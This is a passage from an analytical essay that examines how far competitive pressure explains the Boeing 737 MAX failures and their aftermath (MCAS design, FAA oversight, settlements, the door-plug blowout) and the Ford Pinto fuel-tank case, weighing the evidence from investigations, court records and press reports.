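Senior managers on the MAX programme kept a clock in their conference room that counted down to the aircraft's first power-up and first flight. Keith Leverkuhn, the programme's general manager, called it an "excitement generator" and said that staff had to be thorough but also had a schedule to meet. After the first flight, in January 2016, Boeing gave Teal company stock, partly to thank him for keeping to the schedule.

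In 2012, to save money, Boeing also cut 2,000 hours from avionics regression testing, which checks that an aircraft's electronics still work after a change. It considered removing another 3,000 hours of flight-test support and 8,000 hours of work on an engineering simulator, but the staff do not say that it made those cuts.

The countdown clock and the lost test hours are good evidence of schedule and cost pressure. The House Transportation Committee attributes the tight schedule to competition with Airbus. This is plausible because Airbus had launched its aircraft eight months earlier and was taking orders. However, managers also use countdown clocks in programmes with no competitor, and bonuses for finishing on time are common. The committee also does not show that the lost test hours would have exposed the fault in MCAS.

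### Why MCAS relied on one sensor

MCAS originally worked only at high speeds, in conditions that airline pilots rarely meet, and could move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees. In early 2016 Boeing's test pilots found that the MAX also handled poorly close to a stall at lower speeds. To meet the FAA's requirements for behaviour near a stall, Boeing let MCAS operate at those speeds too and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. Leverkuhn and Teal approved the change on 30 March 2016, but Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if one or more components failed.

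Within hours of the approval, Forkner asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operations manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee's staff could not establish whether Forkner knew about it, or whether anyone coordinated the approval and the request.

Several Boeing employees had come close to identifying the fault. In a simulator test in 2012, one test pilot responded to an unwanted MCAS activation in about four seconds, with help from a colleague. Another took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic", a word that in aviation safety normally means the loss of the aircraft. An engineer asked whether Boeing should rate the failure as catastrophic, since some pilots might not recognise it quickly enough. Boeing gave it a less serious rating, which did not require a second sensor. Six internal documents between 2015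 and 2018 mentioned the ten-second result, but congressional staff found no evidence that Boeing shared this result with the FAA. Boeing replied that no rule required it to share those documents.

In December 2015 an engineer asked whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS. The following June, MCAS worked against a test pilot who was trying to adjust the stabiliser, and an engineer asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty. A colleague replied, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down at once. Another thought that repeated activations were not a safety matter, although he saw that a pilot might fight the software and end up with the stabiliser badly out of position. Participants at a meeting on 22 June decided that a faulty sensor did not justify a redesign.

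These exchanges look more like misjudgement than a decision to trade safety for speed. The engineers who dismissed the concerns seem to have believed their own answers. Teal told the committee's staff that when he approved the redesign he didn't know that MCAS depended on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. Pressure to finish may have made people quicker to close awkward questions. Whoever wrote the notes of the June meeting was apparently pleased that the changes agreed there needed no more flight tests. But nobody in the quoted emails rejects a second sensor in order to keep up with Airbus or save money.

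Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for the KC-46, a refuelling tanker it made for the US Air Force. That version took data from at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and pilots could override it by pulling back on the control column. After the crashes, Boeing planned to connect the MAX's version to both of the sensors already on the aircraft and stop it from activating repeatedly. Boeing could therefore have answered the A320neo with a re-engined 737 that had a safer MCAS.

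The wish to avoid simulator training may have discouraged engineers from reopening the design, since a more complex MCAS would have drawn the regulators' attention. If so, Airbus played a larger, though still indirect, part in the fault. This suspicion is reasonable, but none of the emails about the sensor confirms it.

### What Boeing and its managers say

Boeing denies hiding MCAS. In a September 2020 letter to the committee, it wrote that its employees had repeatedly told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about the software, by name, and had called it new. It said it had also told regulators many times about the 2016 expansion, and that FAA staff had seen the expanded version in flight tests. The committee's staff agree that MCAS was technically an extension of Speed Trim, and they found that a 2014 presentation had described MCAS to Southwest. But they say Boeing played down how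 important and how different it was.

Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive at the time of the crashes, said the manuals omitted MCAS because pilots needed to know how to fly the aircraft, not the details of every system. Boeing said engineers and pilots had considered repeated activation of MCAS by a faulty sensor and concluded, from their combined experience, that crews could handle it with familiar techniques. Teal said he had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom reported to him directly.

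Boeing's explanation for leaving MCAS out of the pilot manuals, that it wanted to avoid overloading pilots, is hard to reconcile with the 2013 notes. They list cost and certification as the reasons for playing down MCAS and do not mention overloading pilots. Boeing's explanation for relying on a single sensor, that it expected crews to cope if MCAS misfired, is more convincing, because emails from 2016 show engineers and test pilots persuading one another that crews would.

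Boeing was also slow to disclose a separate fault. The MAX was supposed to warn pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but on more than 80% of the fleet the alert did not work unless the airline had bought an optional display. Boeing noticed this in August 2017 but decided not to correct it until 2020, when it planned to introduce a larger MAX. It told neither the FAA nor its customers until after the Lion Air crash. Boeing blamed a software supplier for the fault, though its own tests in 2015 had failed to detect it. The FAA did not consider the alert necessary for safety. Still, Boeing's decision to wait three years put convenience ahead of caution, and it can be explained without competition from Airbus.

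### Could the crashes have happened without Airbus?

Boeing's assumptions about pilots explain much of the design. Its engineers expected a crew to treat an unwanted MCAS activation like a runaway stabiliser, a fault that pilots train for, and to deal with it within about four seconds. If four seconds had been realistic, relying on one sensor would have been much less dangerous. The engineers took this assumption from FAA guidance, but an international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, later found no studies to support the guidance. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had never tested how pilots would respond to MCAS with the other alarms going off too.

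A rough calculation also suggests that Boeing's managers misjudged the risk. By January 2020 the crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion, while the penalty in the Southwest contract could hardly have exceeded $400 million. On those figures, avoiding the penalty was worthwhile only if doing so raised the chance of such a disaster by less than about 2 percentage points. The calculation leaves out sales to other airlines that simulator training might have put at risk, so the true threshold was higher. Even so, managers who understood the danger are unlikely to have accepted it for that sum, and they probably thought the chance was close to zero.

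The FAA could have corrected the mistake. It relied on delegated certification, in which a manufacturer's employees, called authorised representatives, approve parts of a design on the regulator's behalf. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. It had initially kept control of two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but it delegated approval of one in December 2016 and the other in January 2017, two months before it certified the aircraft. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised representatives who responded said they had experienced undue pressure.

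The international panel thought that FAA specialists with full knowledge of MCAS would probably have demanded a separate review of it. The panel also thought this review would probably have identified the risk that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the tail surface that pilots move with the control column.

Sources disagree on whether the design broke FAA rules. In a fact sheet on a certification reform bill, the House Transportation Committee (2020) wrote that relying on one sensor contradicted an FAA requirement. But an FAA review in early 2019, which was never finalized, found no violations in how Boeing had certified MCAS. The two findings may differ because of how Boeing rated the failure. Under FAA guidance, no single failure should lead to a catastrophe, and Boeing had formally rated this one as less than catastrophic.

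The 787 Dreamliner had already shown similar weaknesses. Regulators grounded it in 2013 after two battery fires, and the National Transportation Safety Board found flawed safety assumptions at Boeing and inadequate FAA oversight. Boeing had designed the 787 before Airbus launched the A320neo, so the rush to compete with the A320neo cannot explain those failings. But weak oversight is only partly a rival explanation for the 737 MAX crashes, because the argument that competition caused them also depends on oversight having failed.

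Boeing was also under pressure from its shareholders. Many current and former employees told the committee they felt that financial managers had displaced engineers after the company merged in 1997 with McDonnell Douglas, whose DC-10 airliner had also had fatal design faults. Between 2013 and 2019 Boeing spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares and $17.4 billion on dividends, according to the economist William Lazonick, who suggests that this left too little for testing and safety analysis. The total is about six times the estimated cost of developing a new aircraft. Boeing could therefore have afforded more safety work despite competition from Airbus, though these figures don't show that it refused a particular safety measure in order to pay shareholders.

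In the press release *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), Peter DeFazio, the Democrat who chaired the committee, named both Airbus and Wall Street's demand for profits as sources of pressure on Boeing. The two are hard to separate because losing customers to Airbus would also have hurt shareholders. The merger makes the MS NOW argument about too little competition plausible as well, since an industry can lose most of its manufacturers while the remaining two still compete fiercely.

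The increase in production is a weaker explanation. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the factory that built the MAX, warned his managers that schedule pressure was harming quality and said he hesitated to put his own family on a Boeing aircraft. His warnings reflect badly on Boeing's management, but the sensor that failed on the Lion Air flight was a used part rebuilt by a repair company in Florida.

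### What the airlines and crews contributed

The Indonesian investigation also found problems at Lion Air. A mechanic had fitted the rebuilt sensor the day before the crash, and the photographs he offered as proof of the repair showed a different aircraft. The captain of the previous flight made an incomplete log entry, so the next crew did not have the information that had saved his flight. The FAA later revoked the repair company's licence for failures in its records, equipment and training. Lion Air had a poor safety record, and the European Union had banned it from 2007 to 2016.

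Critics have also questioned the pilots' ability, but both Lion Air pilots and the Ethiopian captain had thousands of hours on 737s. The Ethiopian first officer had only 207 hours on the type, and the captain had reportedly not trained on the airline's MAX simulator. A whistleblower accused Ethiopian Airlines of poor repairs and false records, but the Ethiopian investigation's interim report described an aircraft with no known technical problems before the flight.

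Better maintenance or a quicker response from the crew might have saved flight 610. Poor maintenance and a slow response explain the false sensor readings and the crew's failure to recover, but not why one bad sensor could push an airliner into a dive. Two airlines with very different reputations lost aircraft in nearly the same way, which points to the design the aircraft shared. CNN counted at least 216 reports since 2004 of sensors of this type failing or needing repair, replacement or adjustment. A manufacturer had to expect some bad readings and some slow crews.

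### How much of the blame belongs to competition?

The answer differs for each of Boeing's decisions.

| Decision | Evidence of pressure from Airbus | Would Boeing probably have decided differently without Airbus? |
|---|---|---|
| Re-engining the 737 in 2011 | Strong and direct | Yes, at least for some years |
| Avoiding simulator training and playing down MCAS | Indirect, through customers and costs | Perhaps, but the savings would have tempted a monopolist too |
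| Relying on one sensor and not repeating the failure analysis in 2016 | Little beyond general schedule pressure | Probably not |

Without the A320neo, Boeing would probably have kept the 737 NG in production longer and then replaced it with a new aircraft. There would have been no MAX in 2018 and so no crashes of this kind. But this is weak support for the race argument, because the A320neo caused every safe MAX flight in the same sense. It matters more whether competition from Airbus made Boeing less careful with the aircraft it chose to build. The evidence for that is strongest on training and weakest on the sensor.

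The committee investigated Boeing and the FAA, not Airbus, so its report is little help in judging whether Airbus lowered its own standards. Airbus made the same commercial choice first, but nothing in the report suggests that it weakened a safety system in the process. The case therefore doesn't support the idea that the two firms pushed each other to lower their safety standards. At most, it shows that Boeing lowered its standards because it was behind.

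Once MCAS existed, the other factors could have been enough to cause the crashes. A company with no competitor could also have made mistaken assumptions about pilots, had a weak regulator and saved money on training. Competition therefore contributed to the crashes but was not the main cause. Hendrycks and colleagues claim roughly this, although their brief account of Boeing leaves out the mistakes that made the aircraft dangerous.

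## What restrained Boeing after the crashes, and did it hold?

Very little restrained Boeing between the two crashes. The FAA expected more accidents if MCAS stayed as it was, but it let airlines keep flying the MAX. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, the day after the Ethiopian Airlines crash, and the European Union did so on 12 March. The FAA followed on 13 March, hours after Canada and four and a half months after the Lion Air crash.

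### Twenty months on the ground

The grounding lasted 20 months (Fortune, 2024). It hurt Boeing quickly, because airlines pay most of an aircraft's price on delivery and Boeing could not deliver the MAX. In January 2020 it stopped building the MAX for about four months. Compensation for airlines and extra production costs made up nearly all of the $19 billion that the crashes had cost Boeing by then. The regulators' decision to ground the aircraft has therefore cost Boeing far more than the criminal case.

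The FAA lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020, after Boeing had made its planned changes to MCAS and pilots could overcome the software with the control column. Airlines also had to train MAX pilots in a simulator. Boeing had spent years trying to spare them that expense, but in January 2020 it recommended the training itself.

The FAA also took back one of the powers it had delegated to Boeing. Boeing's employees had been issuing airworthiness certificates, which confirm that an individual aircraft is safe to operate, on the regulator's behalf. According to the FAA (2025), it ended this for the MAX in 2019 and, because of poor production quality, for the 787 in 2022.

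### The 2020 certification law

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, and several of its provisions address specific failures in the MAX's approval. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can operate safety-critical functions without a pilot's command, and how that system can fail. The FAA may not delegate approval of a critical new design feature until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond. It must also vet the manufacturers' employees who represent it, and managers who interfere with those employees' work face civil penalties.

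Congress gave up one of the Act's provisions under commercial pressure. That provision barred the FAA from approving airliners without a central alerting system after 27 December 2022. Boeing had obtained an exception from that requirement for the first MAX and was still seeking approval for two more versions, the small 737-7 and the large 737-10. Its chief executive, David Calhoun, warned that Boeing might drop the 737-10, and Congress removed the deadline for both versions just before it took effect. In exchange, Congress required a better angle-of-attack system and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. According to AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, new 737s must have these from October 2027 and existing MAXs by October 2029, eleven years after the Lion Air crash.

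The rest of the law seems to have made approval much harder. The FAA had certified the first MAX 13 months after its first flight and had delegated most of the certification plans to Boeing. It took almost a decade to review the 737-7, which it certified on 3 August 2026. The FAA (2026) says it performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors. It also required changes to the flight-control software and crew alerts, and a new engine anti-ice system, because the old one could overheat the engine inlet and weaken the surrounding structure.

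The 737-10 first flew in 2021. Centre for Aviation's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10, deliveries to commence* (2026) reports that the FAA certified it on 20 October 2026. Airlines had ordered 1,555, more than 30% of the MAXs Boeing still had to deliver. The FAA thus held up a large part of Boeing's future income for years, though some of the delay came from technical problems, such as the anti-ice system, that Boeing had to solve in any case.

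### The 2021 settlement

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States because two of its technical pilots had hidden the expansion of MCAS from the FAA group that decided how much training pilots needed. The department agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing paid more than $2.5 billion and built a programme to prevent further fraud.

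Shepardson, Johnson and Rucinski report in *Boeing to pay $2.5 billion to settle U.S. criminal probe* that the settlement consisted of a $243.6 million fine, $500 million for a victims' families fund, and $1.77 billion for airlines. Boeing took a new charge of only $743.6 million against its earnings, equal to the fine plus the families' fund, so it had apparently already set aside the airlines' share.

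Boeing admitted that cheap training made the MAX more attractive to 737 operators than switching to a new aircraft such as its rival's. This admission is a clearer link to competition with Airbus than the emails about training provide. Prosecutors charged only one individual over the deception, Mark Forkner, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022.

### What customers could do

By their own counts, Boeing delivered 806 aircraft in 2018, the year before the grounding, and Airbus delivered 800. Boeing's deliveries fell to 380 in 2019 and 157 in 2020, while Airbus delivered 863 and 566. Customers also cancelled more than 600 MAX orders in 2020. It is hard to know how many customers cancelled to punish Boeing, because the pandemic had sharply reduced air travel and the long delay allowed many to cancel without a penalty.

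Few airlines had a good alternative to the 737 MAX. An airline that flew only 737s, as Southwest did, would have had to retrain its pilots and mechanics and buy a new stock of parts before it could use Airbus aircraft. It would also have had to wait, because Airbus had already sold several years of A320neo production and no third manufacturer could supply similar aircraft in large numbers. Ryanair ordered 75 more MAXs about two weeks after the FAA lifted the grounding.

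Jalopnik's *FAA Finally Certifies Boeing 737 Max 10 For Commercial Delivery* reports that Boeing recently overtook Airbus in annual sales. By the end of September 2026, Boeing had taken 7,350 orders for the MAX and delivered nearly 2,500, according to ANI's *Boeings 737-10 receives FAA certification, deliveries expected to begin in coming months*. The remaining orders, roughly 4,850, would take more than nine years to fill at the current pace of about 42 aircraft a month. With a backlog that long, a cancelled order costs Boeing little for years. Its income depends on how many aircraft it can deliver, and regulators have much more control over that than any single customer does.

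### The door plug

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737-9, a version of the MAX, about six minutes after it left Portland, Oregon. The panel was a door plug, which fills an opening where some airlines have an extra exit. Seven passengers and a flight attendant suffered minor injuries, and the crew landed safely.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that four bolts had been missing since before Boeing delivered the aircraft three months earlier. The NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) describes how this happened:

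1. On 18 September 2023, workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, opened the plug so that others could repair some rivets nearby.
2. Nobody created the record that Boeing requires when workers remove a part.
3. Workers closed the plug the next day without the bolts. None of the specialists in this task was on duty.
4. Without a record, nobody knew to inspect the work.
5. The plug crept upwards by fractions of an inch on each flight until it came free.

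Boeing's workers had been breaking the rules on removing parts for at least ten years, according to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025). The FAA had accepted fixes from Boeing that did not work, and the agency's inspection and record systems were too weak to show that the same violations kept recurring. Boeing was also still developing its safety management system, a formal method of finding risks before they cause accidents. It had begun this work in 2016 to settle 13 enforcement cases, Manufacturing Dive reported.

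None of the earlier checks had caught this problem. The grounding and the 2020 Act dealt mainly with design and approval, while the 2021 settlement focused on what Boeing told regulators and customers. The FAA itself was issuing airworthiness certificates for every new MAX in 2023, so it must have cleared this plane, probably because the cabin wall hid the plug and Boeing's records didn't show that anyone had opened it.

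The evidence that competition caused the blowout is weak. The NTSB blamed poor training, guidance and oversight. Prosecutors later found that senior executives had prioritized moving aircraft through the factories over reducing out-of-sequence work, which is work finished later than planned, when mistakes are more likely. A company with years of unfilled orders would face that schedule pressure even without a rival.

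### How the criminal case ended

The blowout came two days before the 2021 settlement's three-year term expired. In May 2024 the Justice Department declared that Boeing had broken the settlement. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) credits Boeing with considerable improvements, including a central compliance office, which it had lacked during the fraud. But the office was too little involved in the factories. Boeing had received hundreds of reports of workers wrongly stamping jobs as complete, and some workers at its 787 plant in South Carolina had stamped work that nobody had finished.

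In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty. The deal required it to pay a second fine of $243.6 million and spend at least $455 million on compliance and safety over three years, according to Manufacturing Dive. An independent monitor would supervise the company. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal that December, objecting to its diversity requirement for choosing the monitor and to the small role it left for the court.

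The rejection led to a milder deal. The non-prosecution agreement of 29 May 2025 kept the second fine and the $455 million of spending, and added $444.5 million for the families. Boeing no longer had to plead guilty, and it could choose its own compliance consultant instead of accepting a monitor (Fortune, 2025). The Washington Legal Foundation (2025) wrote that such an agreement is "as good as it gets" for a company that prosecutors have already charged.

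O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025. Some of the families appealed, but the Fifth Circuit ruled in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that it could not review the merits of the dismissal and that Boeing's breach had made any challenge to the 2021 settlement moot. The families' lawyer complained in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the court had called their challenge premature in 2023 and now called it too late. The court refused a rehearing in May 2026, and its ruling took effect on 18 June, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. Prosecutors can still bring the charge back if Boeing breaks the new agreement.

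Boeing's two settlements with the Justice Department total about $3.7 billion, including $455 million that Boeing spends on its own programmes. Boeing doesn't publish the MAX's revenue, but if airlines paid about $50 million per aircraft after discounts, deliveries so far have brought in roughly $125 billion. The settlements equal about 3% of that. The two fines, which the department says reached the legal maximum, equal about 0.4%, or the price of ten aircraft.

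### Lawsuits by families and airlines

Boeing settled most of the families' lawsuits without a trial, usually on confidential terms. Juries awarded large sums in the few cases they decided. Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash* reports that a jury awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer in August 2026. Another jury awarded nearly $50 million to the family of 24-year-old Samya Stumo. If every family had received similar amounts, Boeing would have paid $10 billion to $17 billion, but the private settlements may have been much smaller.

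Because Boeing had accepted responsibility, the Stumo trial dealt only with how much it should pay. Nadia Milleron, Stumo's mother, argues in an interview in Fraternité's *Le jury accorde 50 millions de dollars à la famille d'une femme* that this kept the family from learning who in the company had made the decisions. Her objection points to a weakness of liability as a check, since a firm can pay in full and still avoid the scrutiny that might show it what to change.

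The lawsuits and payments have also been slow. The families' second fund began paying only in September 2026, according to AVweb's *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*. Law360's *Norwegian Air Affiliates Seek Boeing Exec Depo In 737 Case* reported that in August, subsidiaries of the airline Norwegian were still suing Boeing for allegedly overstating the MAX's safety.

### A limit on production

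The FAA responded to the blowout much faster than the courts did. Within three weeks it capped MAX production at 38 aircraft a month. The cap had little effect for over a year, because investigations and a strike of almost eight weeks kept production below it, as Value the Markets' *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight* explained. But Boeing could not exceed the cap without first satisfying FAA inspectors. They let it build 42 a month in October 2025, according to Yamat and Funk (2025), and the limit had reached 47 by the summer of 2026.

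By comparison, the FAA proposed a fine of only $3.1 million for the blowout and other alleged violations, about 6% of the price of one aircraft by the estimate above.

Boeing says its factory teams, which once decided for themselves whether an unfinished aircraft should move down the line, now apply common criteria. Boeing's head of quality said this had helped halve the work done out of place, according to HeadTopics' *Boeing Targets 47 Monthly 737s by Early 2027*. That figure is the company's own, but the FAA has partly endorsed the improvement. From September 2025, Boeing and the agency issued airworthiness certificates in alternate weeks and reached similar findings. In July 2026, the FAA handed the task back to Boeing completely (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*).

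### Which checks changed Boeing's conduct?

| Check | How soon it acted | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 4.5 months after the first crash, 3 days after the second | Safer MCAS and simulator training |
| 2020 Act | 26 months after the first crash | Closer review of new designs, with one deadline removed |
| Criminal case | 26 months to the first settlement, 7 years to the dismissal | A compliance office with little reach into the factories |
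| Civil lawsuits | Some still open after nearly 8 years | No clear change |
| Lost orders and deliveries | Within a year | No clear change apart from pressure to end the grounding |
| Production cap | Less than 3 weeks after the blowout | Probably better control of factory work |

Boeing changed most when the FAA could stop it from delivering aircraft until it fixed a specific fault. The settlements had little effect on their own because they came too late and were too small relative to the MAX's revenue. Even the strongest checks took effect only after an accident, and regulators grounded the MAX only after the Ethiopian Airlines crash had killed 157 people.

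Boeing has not yet tested the factory changes with a large increase in production. In November 2026 it was still making only about 42 MAXs a month and was cutting 5% of its commercial workforce. Its chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, wants to reach 52 a month in the second half of 2027, according to Centre for Aviation's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027* (2026). The non-prosecution agreement could expire as early as the end of May 2027, just before the planned increase.

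## Did competition produce unsafe cars?

Boeing had one serious rival, while Ford, the Japanese airbag maker Takata and Volkswagen each had several. Ford wanted a small car cheap enough to sell against imports. Takata wanted carmakers to buy its airbags instead of another supplier's. Volkswagen wanted to sell diesels to Americans, but its engineers did not know how to meet the emissions limit at a price customers would pay.

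### The Pinto's fuel tank

In the late 1960s Volkswagen's Beetle and small Japanese cars were winning American customers, and Ford built no cars that small in North America. Its leaders argued for two years about whether to build one. According to *Pinto Madness*, the 1977 Mother Jones article that made the Pinto notorious, Ford's president, Semon Knudsen, was willing to leave small cars to the importers because Ford made good money on larger ones. Lee Iacocca, then a vice president, warned that the importers would take the whole market, and he won the argument. The Pinto went on sale in September 1970, a day after General Motors launched its own small car, the Chevrolet Vega. Competition therefore influenced Ford's decision to build the Pinto as clearly as competition from Airbus influenced Boeing's decision to build the 737 MAX.

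Iacocca wanted a car that weighed no more than 2,000 pounds, cost no more than $2,000 and reached showrooms for the 1971 model year. That left about 25 months to develop it, compared with the usual 43. Making the machines that stamp a car's parts takes about 18 months, so Ford began on them while engineers were still designing the car. Changing the car's structure after that could require altering expensive machinery.

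According to the California Court of Appeal's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), Ford styled the Pinto before engineering it, and the chosen shape put the fuel tank behind the rear axle, with only 9 or 10 inches of space to absorb a collision. The bumper was little more than a chrome strip, and the rear lacked the reinforcing beams that Ford used in its overseas cars. When another car hit a Pinto from behind, the tank could slide forward onto exposed bolts on the axle housing and tear open. Gaps could also appear around the wheel wells and let fuel into the cabin.

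Ford's prototypes leaked badly when a moving barrier hit them at 21 miles per hour. In modified cars, a rubber bladder inside the tank prevented leaks at that speed, and cars with the tank above the axle passed a test at 31 miles per hour. The court listed the cost of each remedy, including $2.35 for a shield between the tank and the axle housing and $5.25 to $8 for a nylon bladder. For $15.30, less than 1% of the car's price, Ford could have made the tank safe when a large car hit it at 34 to 38 miles per hour.

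Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who had run the crash tests, testified that top management knew of the danger and went ahead to save money. But the appeal judges had to resolve every conflict in the evidence in favour of the victims, who had won at trial, so their opinion is not a neutral history. Copp was reportedly overseas when Ford made some of the early design decisions. Harold MacDonald, whose father had died in a fuel-tank fire, oversaw the Pinto's engineering. He thought a tank above the axle would be more dangerous because it would sit closer to the passengers and luggage could puncture it. That position also would not have worked in the hatchback or the station wagon.

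A Ford report from April 1971 is harder to excuse. It recommended waiting until 1976 to fit protective covers or bladders to the fuel tanks of most Ford models, which would save $10.9 million. The report predicted that the government would require better tanks and considered how long Ford could wait before fitting them. This meets the definition of corner-cutting, although the report also said that further tests might show the covers to be unnecessary. The passages the court quotes don't mention any competitor.

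The evidence that competition influenced the tank's design comes mainly from engineers who spoke to Mother Jones. One said that adding $25 to a subcompact's cost could price it out of the market. Another said that an over-axle tank would have left room for only one set of golf clubs, and added, "You have no idea how stiff the competition is over trunk space." Both remarks are plausible, but they are anonymous and appeared in a hostile article seven years after the car's launch.

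### The cost-benefit memo

Ford did calculate that spending $11 a car to prevent burns would cost more than the burns themselves. But it made the calculation for a different purpose from the one in the best-known version of the story, in which Ford was deciding whether to save its customers or pay for their injuries.

Two Ford analysts wrote the memo in 1973, three years after the Pinto went into production, and Ford sent it to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to oppose a proposed rule. Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977) reprinted the table, whose heading refers to a rollover test, not rear-end collisions. The table covers 11 million cars and 1.5 million light trucks, roughly a year's sales for the whole American industry. The analysts estimated that the rule would prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and 2,100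 vehicle fires. They valued these benefits at $49.5 million, using $200,000 per death, $67,000 per burn and $700 per vehicle, compared with a cost of $137 million.

The $200,000 was the regulator's estimate of what a death cost society, not Ford's forecast of what a jury would award. The memo therefore doesn't compare the cost of repairs with the cost of lawsuits, and it can't explain why Ford put the tank where it did. Mother Jones reported that Ford used the memo for lobbying, but also presented it as the reason Ford took so long to improve the Pinto. Most later writers repeated only the second claim.

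Gary Schwartz, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, set out many of these corrections in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). In *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative* (1999), Lee and Ermann go further and argue that nobody at Ford made a "decision" to market an unsafe car. They see the Pinto as the routine product of separate departments, each following its own procedures. The experience of Dennis Gioia, Ford's recall coordinator in the early 1970s, fits this view. When reports of burned Pintos reached him, he called a meeting, but his colleagues voted against a recall because there were few reports and no proven defect. None of them knew about the crash tests. Gioia later learned of the tests and called a second meeting, where the group again decided against a recall, partly because the Pinto met Ford's internal standard.

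Lee and Ermann's argument works better for the original design and the recall office than for the 1971 report, because that report estimated the savings from delay, and people can make a choice even while following a routine.

### How dangerous was the Pinto?

Mother Jones claimed that Pinto fires had killed at least 500 and perhaps as many as 900 people who would otherwise have escaped serious injury. NHTSA found 27 deaths and 24 non-fatal burn injuries in rear-end collisions up to the middle of 1977. A columnist who had repeated the popular story retracted it in WardsAuto's *My Somewhat Begrudging Apology To Ford Pinto*, citing Schwartz's figure of 27. The Center for Auto Safety, a campaign group that had asked for a recall in 1974, later put NHTSA's count at 26. The number of deaths caused by the design could be lower, because NHTSA did not try to establish how many of these people would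 have survived in a better car, or higher, if NHTSA missed some crashes.

Schwartz reports that in 1975 and 1976 Pintos made up 1.9% of the cars on American roads and were in 1.9% of the fatal crashes that involved fire. Their overall death rate was close to those of the Vega and the AMC Gremlin, and clearly lower than those of the Beetle and the Toyota Corolla. The Pinto's reputation as a uniquely deadly car is therefore wrong. But its tank was not harmless, since the Pinto did somewhat worse than the average small car in rear-end collisions with fire.

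Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website, tells AI developers that Ford sold the Pinto under intense competitive pressure although it "routinely flunked" rear-end safety tests, and that this "cost many lives". The pressure was real, but the tests were Ford's own, and there was no federal standard for rear-end collisions at the time. NHTSA proposed one in January 1969, made the proposal stricter in August 1970 and did not apply a final rule until the 1977 models. Hendrycks and colleagues have better evidence in the imports and the 25-month schedule, though neither explains why Ford didn't change the tank once the car was selling well.

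### The verdict, the recall and the acquittal

In May 1972 a Pinto stalled on a California freeway and another car hit it from behind. The driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe injuries. In 1978 a jury awarded Grimshaw $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, but the judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million. Gray's family received about $560,000. Ford said the other car had been going faster than 50 miles per hour, which few fuel tanks would have withstood, but the appeal court accepted a speed of 28 to 37 miles per hour.

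The California Court of Appeal upheld the punitive damages because a manufacturer might otherwise treat compensation as a cost of doing business. A rough calculation supports the judges' point. Fitting the $15.30 package to the roughly 2.4 million Pintos built up to 1976 would have cost about $36 million. At the values in the 1973 memo, the deaths and injuries NHTSA counted come to only $7 million. But 27 awards as large as those to Grimshaw and the Grays would have cost Ford nearly $180 million. Ford had a financial reason to fix the tank only if it expected juries to award far more than the regulator's values, and in 1970 it had little reason to expect that.

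NHTSA opened its investigation in August 1977, the day after Mother Jones publicised its article at a press conference. The agency's engineers drove a heavy car into the Pinto. They had weighted the heavy car's nose so that it would slide under the Pinto's bumper, and turned on its headlights to provide a spark. Most small cars of the time would probably have failed too, but NHTSA pursued only the Pinto to a recall. In June 1978 Ford recalled 1.5 million Pintos and Mercury Bobcats, a nearly identical model, to fit a plastic shield and a better filler pipe.

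Two months later three teenage girls died when a van hit their Pinto in Indiana, and the state charged Ford with reckless homicide. Hostile publicity built up before the trial, according to Epstein, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Ford had the trial moved to a town about fifty miles away. Because the law was new, prosecutors had to show that Ford had been reckless in failing to warn or repair, not in designing the car. The jury acquitted Ford in March 1980.

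It is uncertain how many lives the federal rule on fuel tanks saved. An early evaluation credited it with preventing 400 deaths a year, but a later one by NHTSA found fewer fires in car crashes and no effect on deaths. The evidence is better for a much later upgrade to the rear-impact test, which NHTSA linked to a 50 to 60% reduction in fires and an estimated 23 lives saved a year.

Competition contributed to the Pinto's faults. It led Ford to limit the car's price and rush its development, and both made Ford less willing to change the tank. But American carmakers had long put tanks behind the axle, and no rule prohibited it. According to the appeal court, European and Japanese makers of small cars preferred to put the tank above the axle, so the importers Ford feared had not set a lower standard for it to follow.

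### Takata's cheaper propellant

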